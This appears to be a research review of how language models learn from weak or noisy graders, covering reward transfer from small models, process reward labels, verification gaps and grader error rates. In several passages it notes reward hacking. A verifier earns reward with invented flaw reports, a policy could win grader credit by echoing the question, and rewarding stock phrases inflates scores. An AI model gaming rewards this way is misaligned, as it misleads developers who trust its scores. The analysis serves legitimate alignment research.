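$$r(v \mid s) = \log \pi_T(v \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)$$

where π_T is the small model after reinforcement learning and π_ref is the same model before it. The reward is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if training made it less likely. Whatever the small model already preferred before training cancels out.

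There is a theoretical reason to treat this difference as a reward. Reinforcement learning often maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Taking logarithms, the change in an answer's log-probability equals its reward divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt. The two versions of the small model therefore encode the reward that separates them, to the extent that training came close to this ideal. If the student maximizes the recovered reward with a similar penalty of weight α, its ideal policy is

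$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where π_S is the student before this training, *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer.

Suppose there are only two continuations, a good one and a bad one. Training raised the small model's probability of the good one from 0.5 to 0.6, and the student's probability is already 0.8. Matching the small model would lower the student's probability to 0.6. With α = 1, the new method instead multiplies the student's 0.8 by 0.6/0.5 and its 0.2 by 0.4/0.5. After rescaling so the two sum to 1, the good continuation has a probability of about 0.86.

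Feng and colleagues applied one small model's change to three students. The small model had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024 and from 24.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025.

| Student | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The transfer took about four hours on eight processors. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took 160 hours on the 1.5B model and 320 hours on the 7B model, each on 32 processors. Training the small model and transferring the change gave the 7B model a higher score than training it directly for the same number of steps.

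More of this reward can come with a lower score. Training on answers of up to 6,000 tokens moved a student further in the teacher's direction than training on answers of up to 2,000 tokens, but the student scored 45.6% instead of 48.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the text late in a long answer is unfamiliar to both versions of the small model, so the difference between them is mostly noise.

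Feng and colleagues' method did less well in a later comparison. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 8B students with 4B teachers on competition mathematics and two kinds of logic and text puzzle. Averaged over the tasks and five points in training, Feng and colleagues' method scored 37.8, ordinary GRPO with answer checks scored 45.4, and filtered imitation in the manner of Yuan and colleagues scored 48.6. These students started at 13.2, far below their teachers' 44.0, whereas two of the three students in the table above began ahead of their teacher. Feng and colleagues' method may work better for refining a strong student than for teaching one far behind. Park and colleagues also used its original settings, which may not suit these tasks.

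The paper's own method, which scored 60.8, keeps the answer checks and uses the small model only to adjust the size of each update. If an update has a component of 3 along the direction in which training changed the small model and 4 at right angles to it, the method enlarges the 3 to 4.5 and leaves the 4 unchanged. After a warm-up period, it also enlarges components that point the opposite way. The small model can therefore speed up learning but cannot make the student more like itself. On one set of logic puzzles, the student reached about 88% with a small model that solved 29%.

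In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the student imitates an artificial teacher, built by adding the small model's change to the student's own starting predictions. An 8B student trained this way scored 51.8% on competition mathematics, compared with 48.8% for the 4B expert and 46.5% when the student copied the expert directly.

In all these experiments, the small model had trained on checked answers, so the student indirectly receives some information from an answer key as well as the weak model's own judgment.

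### When the reward is weak

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead weakened the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using very few problems, wrong answer keys, or rewards the model generated for itself.

To compare runs, they defined a saturation step, the first training step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. After that, the model has little left to learn from its training problems. With only eight mathematics problems, the models behaved very differently:

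| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Gain on AMC | Gain on a hard science set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

Llama mastered the eight problems fastest and improved least on new ones, which suggests that it was memorizing. The saturation step ranks the models only roughly, since the general Qwen model saturated earlier than the mathematics version but gained slightly more on MATH-500. The difference between families probably comes from their training data. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. On graph puzzles, which are rare in training data, a Qwen model also saturated earlier and needed more examples.

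For the second test, Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the correct answers in the answer key with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated a key with 30% wrong answers. Qwen kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70%. Llama got worse at 50%, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost identically regardless of how many answers in the key were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

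Rewards without any answer key did worst. Rewarding a model for its own certainty eventually ruined performance in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority of its own answers helped only the mathematics-specialized Qwen models. A 3B Qwen model improved on science, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single answer to maximize agreement. Agreement among different models may be a safer signal. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), fine-tuning on solutions that matched the consensus of other models added 4.5 points on MATH-500, compared with 1.5 for solutions that matched the model's own majority answer and 5.5 for solutions that matched the true answers. Each figure comes from a single run.

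Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so exploring too few approaches probably doesn't explain its poor results. Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether each chain of reasoning supported its final answer, a property they call faithfulness. On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than of Qwen's followed from the reasoning before them. But on science all the models were highly faithful, and on graph puzzles Llama was about as faithful as Qwen. The variety of their faithful answers distinguished the models in all three areas.

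If poor reasoning habits caused the problem, teaching the model better ones should fix it. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama3.2-3B on solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, either with the full reasoning or with only the final write-up. Some versions were first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Each version then went through reinforcement learning on eight problems, with 70% of the answer keys wrong, or with majority voting.

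Training on full reasoning made Llama more faithful, delayed saturation, and let it improve in the eight-problem and majority-voting settings. When 70% of the answer keys were wrong, Llama also needed the extra reading. The combination did best in all three settings. Extra reading followed by training on final write-ups failed in the eight-problem and majority-voting settings, so the extra reading could not replace the reasoning examples. The experiment supports faithfulness as a cause but does not isolate it, because the reasoning examples also taught Llama to write much longer solutions. The reasoning examples were also not weak supervision, because the researchers had kept only those with correct answers.

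### Noisy labels for individual steps

A process reward model, which grades each step, could catch a right answer that rests on wrong reasoning. Training one requires many labelled steps, and human labels are expensive. Instead, a model usually completes the solution several times from a given step. In the common "hard" version, the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

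This produces errors in both directions. Suppose a step is wrong, but the completing model corrects the error and reaches the right answer in 20% of attempts. With eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the wrong step is usually labeled correct. Suppose instead that a step is right, but the rest of the problem is hard and the model finishes it in only 10% of attempts. The chance that all eight fail, and the right step is labeled wrong, is 0.9⁸, or 43%. *SCAN* (2025) explains that the label measures whether the completing model can finish from that step, not whether the step is correct.

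A larger completing model does not solve the problem, because it is also better at recovering from mistakes. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared labels based on completions with human labels. Labels from a 1.5B mathematics model were right 65.5% of the time, and labels from a general 32B model 63.1%. They then used a 7B judge to find completions that explicitly corrected the step being labelled, and counted those as failures. This raised a 7B reward model's score from 30.4 to 44.3 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. Letting the reward model revise labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions raised the score to 57.4.

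*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares sources of labels on the same benchmark. A reward model scored 40.1 when trained on 860,000 examples labelled by completion, 46.5 when a 72B judge labelled the same examples, and 56.5 when trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples. On one set of olympiad problems, the model trained on completion labels accepted only 41% of flawless solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels accepted 97%. The lower rate fits the calculation above, since completions fail more often on hard problems. A model trained on only the examples where completion and the judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the data, did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

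*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) extends this filtering to biology, where the task is to predict how suppressing one gene affects another. A 32B judge, run with three different prompts, and several smaller completing models label each step. The method then checks whether the labellers agree on that step and whether they also agree on the 20 steps most similar to it in meaning. The second check draws on the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which a student corrects mistakes that have correctly labelled neighbours.

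A 4B reward model scored about 64.5 on a type of cell it had not seen when trained on 100,000 examples chosen to balance the possible combinations of answers, and 64.0 when trained on all 351,000. But when it chose among another model's answers, training on the full data did slightly better, scoring 70.6 against 68.4 to 69.7 for the balanced data. The judge was eight times the size of the reward model and saw the true final answer, so the supervision was "weak" only in that no expert had verified it.

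### Elicitation or new ability?

Weak supervision can improve a student by teaching it something new or by drawing out an ability it already has but rarely uses, which researchers call elicitation. Most of this evidence suggests elicitation. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama2-70b scored 56.5% on GSM8K without any training when its prompt included four of Gemma-2b's solutions. That is nearly double what it scored after imitating the whole weak dataset, and about the same as after their first stage. Four solutions from a model that is usually wrong are very unlikely to have taught it arithmetic. Yu and colleagues also improved an 8B student, from 17.0% to 23.0% on competition mathematics, using only the difference between ordinary 4B and 0.6B models, both weaker than the student.

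The reinforcement learning experiments are partly designed to elicit abilities the model already has. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. They left the smaller models out of the graph puzzles for the same reason.

A large rise in accuracy is also weak evidence of a new ability. A student that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. If training raises its success rate to 60%, it has become far more reliable at something it could already do. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their students gained knowledge beyond what the base model had, but their main results count only single attempts. Rahman and colleagues found that the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts also rose. This is better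 evidence, although a student that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16. A convincing test would use problems that the untrained student never solves in hundreds of attempts.

Llama comes closest to a model that lacked something it needed to learn from weak rewards. It could learn from all three kinds only after training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and on worked solutions with correct answers.

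## Why might a grader teach what it cannot do itself?

A policy that imitates a teacher copies the teacher's answers, so the teacher's ability to solve problems matters directly. When a policy is trained on grades, it writes its own answers, and the grader only affects which of them become more likely. A grader can therefore reinforce a solution it could not have found, as long as the policy writes that solution and the grader identifies it as correct.

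Filling in a Sudoku grid takes search and planning, but checking a finished one only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and block. A model that fails most puzzles might still grade finished grids accurately.

### How selection raises accuracy

Researchers call this advantage the **generation-verification gap**. Loosely, it is the difference between how well a model can judge answers and how well it can produce them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it more exactly, by what the judging achieves:

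$$\text{gap}(f,g) = Q(f_g) - Q(f)$$

*f* is the policy, *g* is the grader, and *Q* is the average quality of a set of answers. *f_g* is the policy's answers to each prompt, reweighted by the grader's scores. If the grader only accepts or rejects, *f_g* contains just the accepted answers, and the gap is their accuracy minus the accuracy of all the policy's answers. The gap depends on the pair of models and the task, and it can be negative.

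Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly in 40% of its attempts, and the grader accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 40 are right and the grader accepts 32 of them. The other 60 are wrong and it accepts 18. Of the 50 accepted answers, 32 are right, so accuracy after selection is 64%, a gap of 24 points over the policy's original 40%.

If the policy is then trained until its answers look like the accepted ones, it is right 64% of the time. Out of 100 new attempts, the grader accepts 51.2 right answers and 10.8 wrong ones on average. Training the policy to match these raises its accuracy to about 83%.

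Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{accuracy after selection} = \frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}$$

π is the policy's accuracy, *T* is the share of right answers the grader accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false positive rate). The grader's own success rate on the problem appears nowhere. With these values of *T* and *F*, a grader that could solve the problem only 10% of the time would still raise the policy to 64%, whereas a policy that copied its answers exactly would score 10%.

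Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by *T*/*F*, which is 8/3 in the example. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 1.78 after one round and 4.74 after two, and a third would bring it to 12.6, or 93% accuracy. Any grader that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones improves the policy, and one that does the opposite makes it worse.

*J* does not fully determine the result of selection, because selection depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. The grader in the example has a *J* of 0.5. A grader that accepts 55% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones has the same *J*, but it raises a policy from 40% to 88% accuracy in a single round. It rejects nearly half of the right answers, so training requires more attempts, but a much larger share of the answers it accepts are right.

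### What the arithmetic assumes

The policy must already produce right answers some of the time. If π is 0, the formula gives 0 however good the grader is. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), the grader's error rates and the policy's coverage (how well its attempts cover the right answers) together determine how far selection falls short of the best possible result.

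This condition applies to each problem separately. Suppose a policy always solves 40% of its problems and never solves the rest. If a developer pools the accepted answers, 64% of them are correct, because the grader has rejected more answers to the unsolved problems. But the policy's accuracy on each problem is unchanged, so there is nothing for it to learn. Song and colleagues avoid this by reweighting answers within each prompt.

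The grader's error rates must also stay the same from round to round. The wrong answers in the second round resemble those the grader accepted in the first, and if it always accepts those mistakes, accuracy stays at 64%.

Finally, the policy has to reproduce the accepted answers faithfully. Accuracy can rise by more than faithful reproduction would explain. When Song and colleagues trained 7B and 14B models on the models' own accepted solutions to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose by more than the measured gap because the models also learned to put the final answer in the required format.

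Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models from 7B to 72B each judge their own solutions. The gap shrank to nearly zero within two or three rounds, and the later rounds did not follow the rising sequence of the example. Single attempts became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

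### Where judging has outrun producing

Researchers had been training assistants on human preferences between pairs of answers. In an early reinforcement learning test that predates today's reasoning models, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used a language model's preferences instead. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, trained to summarize Reddit posts. Human raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 71% of the time when the largest PaLM 2 supplied the preferences, and 68% of the time when a model the same size as the policy did. The difference was not statistically significant.

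The small labeller agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one and 50% for guessing. Its preferences were still accurate enough to produce almost the same improvement. In a separate experiment on helpful conversation, the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, and raters preferred the trained version 66% of the time. These comparisons are with a starting policy that had plenty of room to improve, so they provide little evidence of how much such a labeller could improve a policy that was already good.

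Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models, which have had no post-training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each of its answers once. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, 8.8% of Qwen2-72B's answers were right, compared with 25.8% of the answers it accepted. This is close to the ideal case, in which a model mostly fails at a task but can still judge its answers well enough to improve on them.

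The smaller models, such as Qwen2-7B, which solved 2.1% of the Sudoku puzzles, gained nothing by judging their own attempts. Checking a Sudoku is easy in principle, but a model has to do it reliably, and Song and colleagues suspect that these models had seen few examples of such checking in pretraining. On mathematics, most medium and large models gained from judging their own answers if they reasoned before giving a score, but the smallest models generally did not.

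A developer can also train a model to judge better. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with models that often accepted mathematical proofs with obvious logical flaws, so the models had almost no advantage in judging proofs over writing them. The researchers had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a verifier to predict the scores. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason, so they trained a second grader to check whether the flaws it reported were real. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as measured by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

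The proof-writing policy started from the verifier's own weights and trained on the verifier's scores. As it improved, its remaining errors became harder to catch, so Shao and colleagues had to improve the verifier too. They did this by running it many times on each new proof. To use invented rates, if a single reading has a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw, sixteen independent readings have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, sixteen readings have a 56% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The check on reported flaws removes false alarms, and it is easier than finding flaws from scratch. In the last two rounds of training, labels produced this way replaced the mathematicians' scores entirely.

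Human experts judged that the finished model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The model also relied on a long search when answering, with 64 initial proofs per problem and 64 readings of each, so these results do not isolate what the policy learned from its grader. They still show that grading without a reference solution can support work at this level. However, the policy was no stronger than the grader, whose judgment came originally from experts.

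### Why solving ability still matters

The selection formula leaves out how well the grader solves problems, but the grader's error rates may depend on that ability. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models from 2B to 72B parameters. Each model answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, then judged the answers of all 15 models without seeing a reference answer.

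Averaged over all problems, models that solved more were also better judges. The correlation was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where it was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, better solvers were only slightly better judges, and balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) levelled off at around 65%. On hard problems in the other two areas, better solvers had no higher balanced accuracy.

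The models' written reasoning suggests why. When asked to check a solution, a model often solves the problem itself and compares the results. If its own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrong rejections contained such a mistake. A grader that works this way loses the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving, so its ability to solve problems limits its ability to grade them.

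In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same data, graders rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. This is awkward for training because correct answers to hard problems are rare and the most important to reinforce, but graders are most likely to reject them.

### Better policies make mistakes that are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues also found that a grader's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, and nearly all the graders showed the same trend in all three subject areas. Graders accepted most right answers from any model, and slightly more from strong ones.

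Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, which a grader can notice without understanding the problem deeply. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the finished solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors, and it found fewer in answers from more capable models.

A fall in the grader's true negative rate from 0.68 to 0.17 removes almost all the benefit of selection, even though its weights and instructions are the same. If the policy is right 40% of the time and the grader accepts 95% of right answers, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to 66% at the higher rate but only 43% at the lower one.

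Song and colleagues found the same tendency when they paired different models as writer and judge. The gap grew as the judge got larger and shrank as the writer got larger, and it did not reliably appear when a small model judged a large one. A grader therefore helps most when the policy has a lot to learn. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, on fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and by 2.5 points afterwards.

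A policy would presumably change in the same way during training. Early on it makes clumsy mistakes that the grader catches, and the mistakes that remain later are the convincing ones. The grader's *J* could then fall from well above zero to near zero, even if nobody changes the grader. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has measured this decline directly in reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues compared separate models from different families, and one policy's errors may change differently as it trains. Still, Shao and colleagues had to retrain their verifier to keep up with their policy, which is consistent with such a decline.

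### Tasks where judging is hard too

Some tasks may have no easy check. To judge an answer to a trivia question, a model mostly needs to know the fact, in which case it could have answered the question itself. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2 models on 3,610 trivia questions. The 72B model answered 41.5% correctly, and judging its own answers changed that by less than a third of a percentage point.

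Research judgment is a more consequential example. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. It estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. The best model in its August 2026 tests, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

Even the human figure took effort to obtain. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by another model, Claude Opus 4.6. At first, two researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, close to chance. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a judgment after the discussion, researchers outside the pair agreed with it 68% of the time. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores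 differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which excludes most of the close calls.

With 92 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so 60% is only narrowly above chance. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but it was the only model that improved with effort in both formats tested.

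The kinds of error a grader makes matter for training. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can average out this error by showing each pair in both orders. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A policy trained on such judgments could raise its reward by sticking close to the question, without having better ideas.

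TASTE may understate what both people and models can do. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work. Proposals are hard to judge in large part because much of what makes them good depends on experiments that have not happened yet, whereas a careful reader can find the flaw in a proof from the text itself.

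### What stricter selection can reach

If the accepted answers still contain too many mistakes, a developer could raise the score required for acceptance. Dorner and colleagues worked out how much this can help using the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of right answers a grader accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts as the required score changes.

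Take two graders that are equally good with a lenient threshold, and a policy that is right 40% of the time:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders, lenient | 80% | 30% | 64% |
| Grader A, strict | 20% | 1% | 93% |
| Grader B, strict | 20% | 7.5% | 64% |

A stricter threshold makes a large difference with grader A and none with grader B, because the ratio of wrong to right answers is about the same among B's top scores as among its passing scores. With either grader, the stricter threshold raises the number of attempts needed per accepted answer, from 2 to about 12 with grader A and 8 with grader B.

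As the threshold rises, the false positive rate approaches zero, and accuracy approaches

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

where *s* is the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point, zero false positives. If the strict thresholds in the table are the highest scores each grader gives, *s* is 20 for A and about 2.7 for B, and further attempts cannot raise accuracy beyond the figures shown. Accuracy reaches 100% only if the grader reserves some of its highest scores for right answers alone. The limit also depends on the policy. On a problem it solves 5% of the time, even grader A would bring it to only 51%.

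The same limit applies to a common alternative, in which the policy writes a fixed number of answers and the grader picks the one it scores highest. As the number of answers grows, only the very top of the grader's scale matters. A grader's overall accuracy reflects all its verdicts, so it predicts poorly how well the grader will pick from many answers.

A developer also cannot find the limit by trying a few attempts and extrapolating. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from selecting among a few attempts are usually compatible with both no further gain and eventual perfect accuracy. In their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K problems and larger models scored its answers. Over the whole test set, graders with 4B and 32B parameters gave the same accuracy when there were few attempts to choose from, and their results differed only as the number of attempts grew. On individual problems,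 the accuracy they calculated from the ROC curve closely matched the accuracy achieved by selection.

These results concern selection at the time of answering, but they also bear on training. Suppose a policy earns 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the penalty approaches zero, the ideal policy produces only answers that the grader accepts, in the same proportions as the starting policy did. This matches a single round of selection, so training in the original example would end at 64% and never reach the 83% of the second round. Dorner and colleagues suggest that the slope of the ROC curve may therefore limit reinforcement learning as well.

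The proof assumes that a grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Many graders reason before they decide, and may reach a different verdict the next time. If every wrong answer has a 30% chance of acceptance on each reading and every right answer has an 80% chance, right answers earn more on average, and the ideal policy with a vanishing penalty would write only right answers. So the same two error rates can lead to a final accuracy of 64% or 100%, depending on whether the grader consistently misjudges particular answers or makes mistakes at random.

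## How much random grading error can training absorb?

Suppose a grader's mistakes are random. It accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, but apart from correctness, nothing about an answer affects the verdict. Two rates then describe the grader completely: the false positive rate *F*, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate *N*, which is the share of right answers it rejects. **Youden's index** combines them:

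$$J = 1 - F - N$$

*J* is the share of right answers the grader accepts, 1 − *N*, minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, *F*. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, a coin flip has a *J* of 0, and a grader that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative *J*. In error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a *J* of about 0.90. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a *J* of about 0.50.

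### From error rates to updates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what GRPO does with such a grader. Take one prompt to which a share *p* of the policy's answers are wrong, and let an accepted answer earn 1 and a rejected answer 0. A right answer then earns 1 − *N* on average and a wrong answer earns *F*, so right answers lead by *J*. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which leaves the lead unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation σ. The average advantage of right answers therefore exceeds that of wrong answers by

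$$\text{gap} = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = (1-N) - Jp$$

where *q* is the share of all answers that the grader accepts. The derivation treats the group as large enough for its mean and standard deviation to match their expected values.

Suppose the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, and 60% of the policy's answers are wrong. Then *J* is 0.5, *q* is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and σ is 0.5. The average advantage is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = +0.6 for right answers and (0.3 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.4 for wrong ones, a gap of 1.0. A perfect grader would accept 40% of the answers, which gives a σ of about 0.49 and a gap of about 2.04, so the errors roughly halve the signal.

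To see how the gap moves the policy, write *p* as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that raising the number *z* makes wrong answers more likely. A wrong answer with advantage *A* pushes *z* up by (1 − *p*)*A*, and a right answer pushes it down by *pA*. Wrong answers occur with frequency *p* and right ones with frequency 1 − *p*, so the average push on *z* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the advantage of wrong answers minus that of right ones, or −*p*(1 − *p*)*J*/σ. A small change in *z* changes *p* by another factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which gives

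$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone decides the direction. If *J* is above 0, wrong answers shrink toward zero. If it is below 0, they take over. At exactly 0 there is no systematic push, though luck in which answers the policy happens to write still moves it a little. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in a small population.

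When *J* is positive, errors slow training down but do not change where it ends, which they summarize as "rate, not fate". As a rule of thumb, a *J* of 0.5 doubles the number of steps. That is about right in the example, but the delay grows as the policy improves. When only 5% of answers are wrong, the gap is 4.6 with the perfect grader and 1.2 with the imperfect one, so training is nearly four times slower. The perfect grader gives almost every answer a 1, so the rare wrong answer stands out. The imperfect grader still rejects a fifth of the right answers, which keeps the rewards spread out, so a wrong answer stands out less. Late in training, if the grader ever rejects right answers, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, and reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many steps. If the grader never rejects right answers, the share falls in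 proportion to 1/*t*², and the same reduction takes about three times as many.

### Testing the theory with random flips

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They treated unit test results as the true verdicts and flipped some of them at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

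| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of *J* predicted the direction of change in every run. The collapse at *J* = −0.1 was much faster than the equation implies, since a *J* so close to zero should change the policy slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that the policy wrote longer answers as it worsened, and that some correct answers lost credit because they exceeded the length limit and automatically scored 0, which pushed the true *J* below −0.1. The experiment is weaker evidence about final accuracy, because accuracy was still rising when the runs stopped and nobody knows whether the noisier runs would have caught up.

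The two settings with a *J* of 0.3 show that *J* alone is not quite enough to predict how much even random errors harm training. Wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections, and the formula for the gap suggests why. When 87% of answers are wrong, accepting 70% of them makes rewards vary widely for reasons unrelated to quality. The gap is about 0.7 in that setting and 1.6 in the setting with wrong rejections. With only eight answers per group, the real difference is smaller, because a grader that rejects nearly everything often leaves a group with no accepted answer to learn from. Later in training, when most answers are right, wrong rejections do more harm.

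Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing answers in a group. They picked a random share of the questions and flipped the grade on every answer to them. With 40% of questions flipped, which gives a *J* of 0.2, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with a peak of 75.85% when no grades were flipped. With 50% flipped, training failed, as expected at a *J* of 0.

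That is a remarkably small loss, but a starting accuracy of 5% suggests that the model was failing for reasons other than weak mathematics, and part of the improvement may have required very little information about correctness. Another of their experiments, which ignored the answers and rewarded only stock phrases such as "we know that" and "let me check", supports this reading. The model's accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space.

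Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of grading errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, its training collapsed when the grades for 30% of questions were flipped, although a *J* of 0.4 should only slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning, since Llama also improved less with clean rewards. The theory cannot explain such a difference because it represents a policy only by its error rate. In a real network, an update that reinforces one bad answer also changes how the model approaches other problems.

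### Errors that affect a whole group at once

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) examines whether it matters how errors are grouped. The policies learned to solve short Python problems from the MBPP set, with three unit tests per problem and 16 answers per group. The reward was the share of tests passed. The researchers flipped 10% of the test results in four ways, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. Scores below are the average reward on the validation problems at the final common checkpoint, with the number of training runs in parentheses.

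| What they flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results for all 16 answers | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for all 16 answers | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| A single test result for one answer | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

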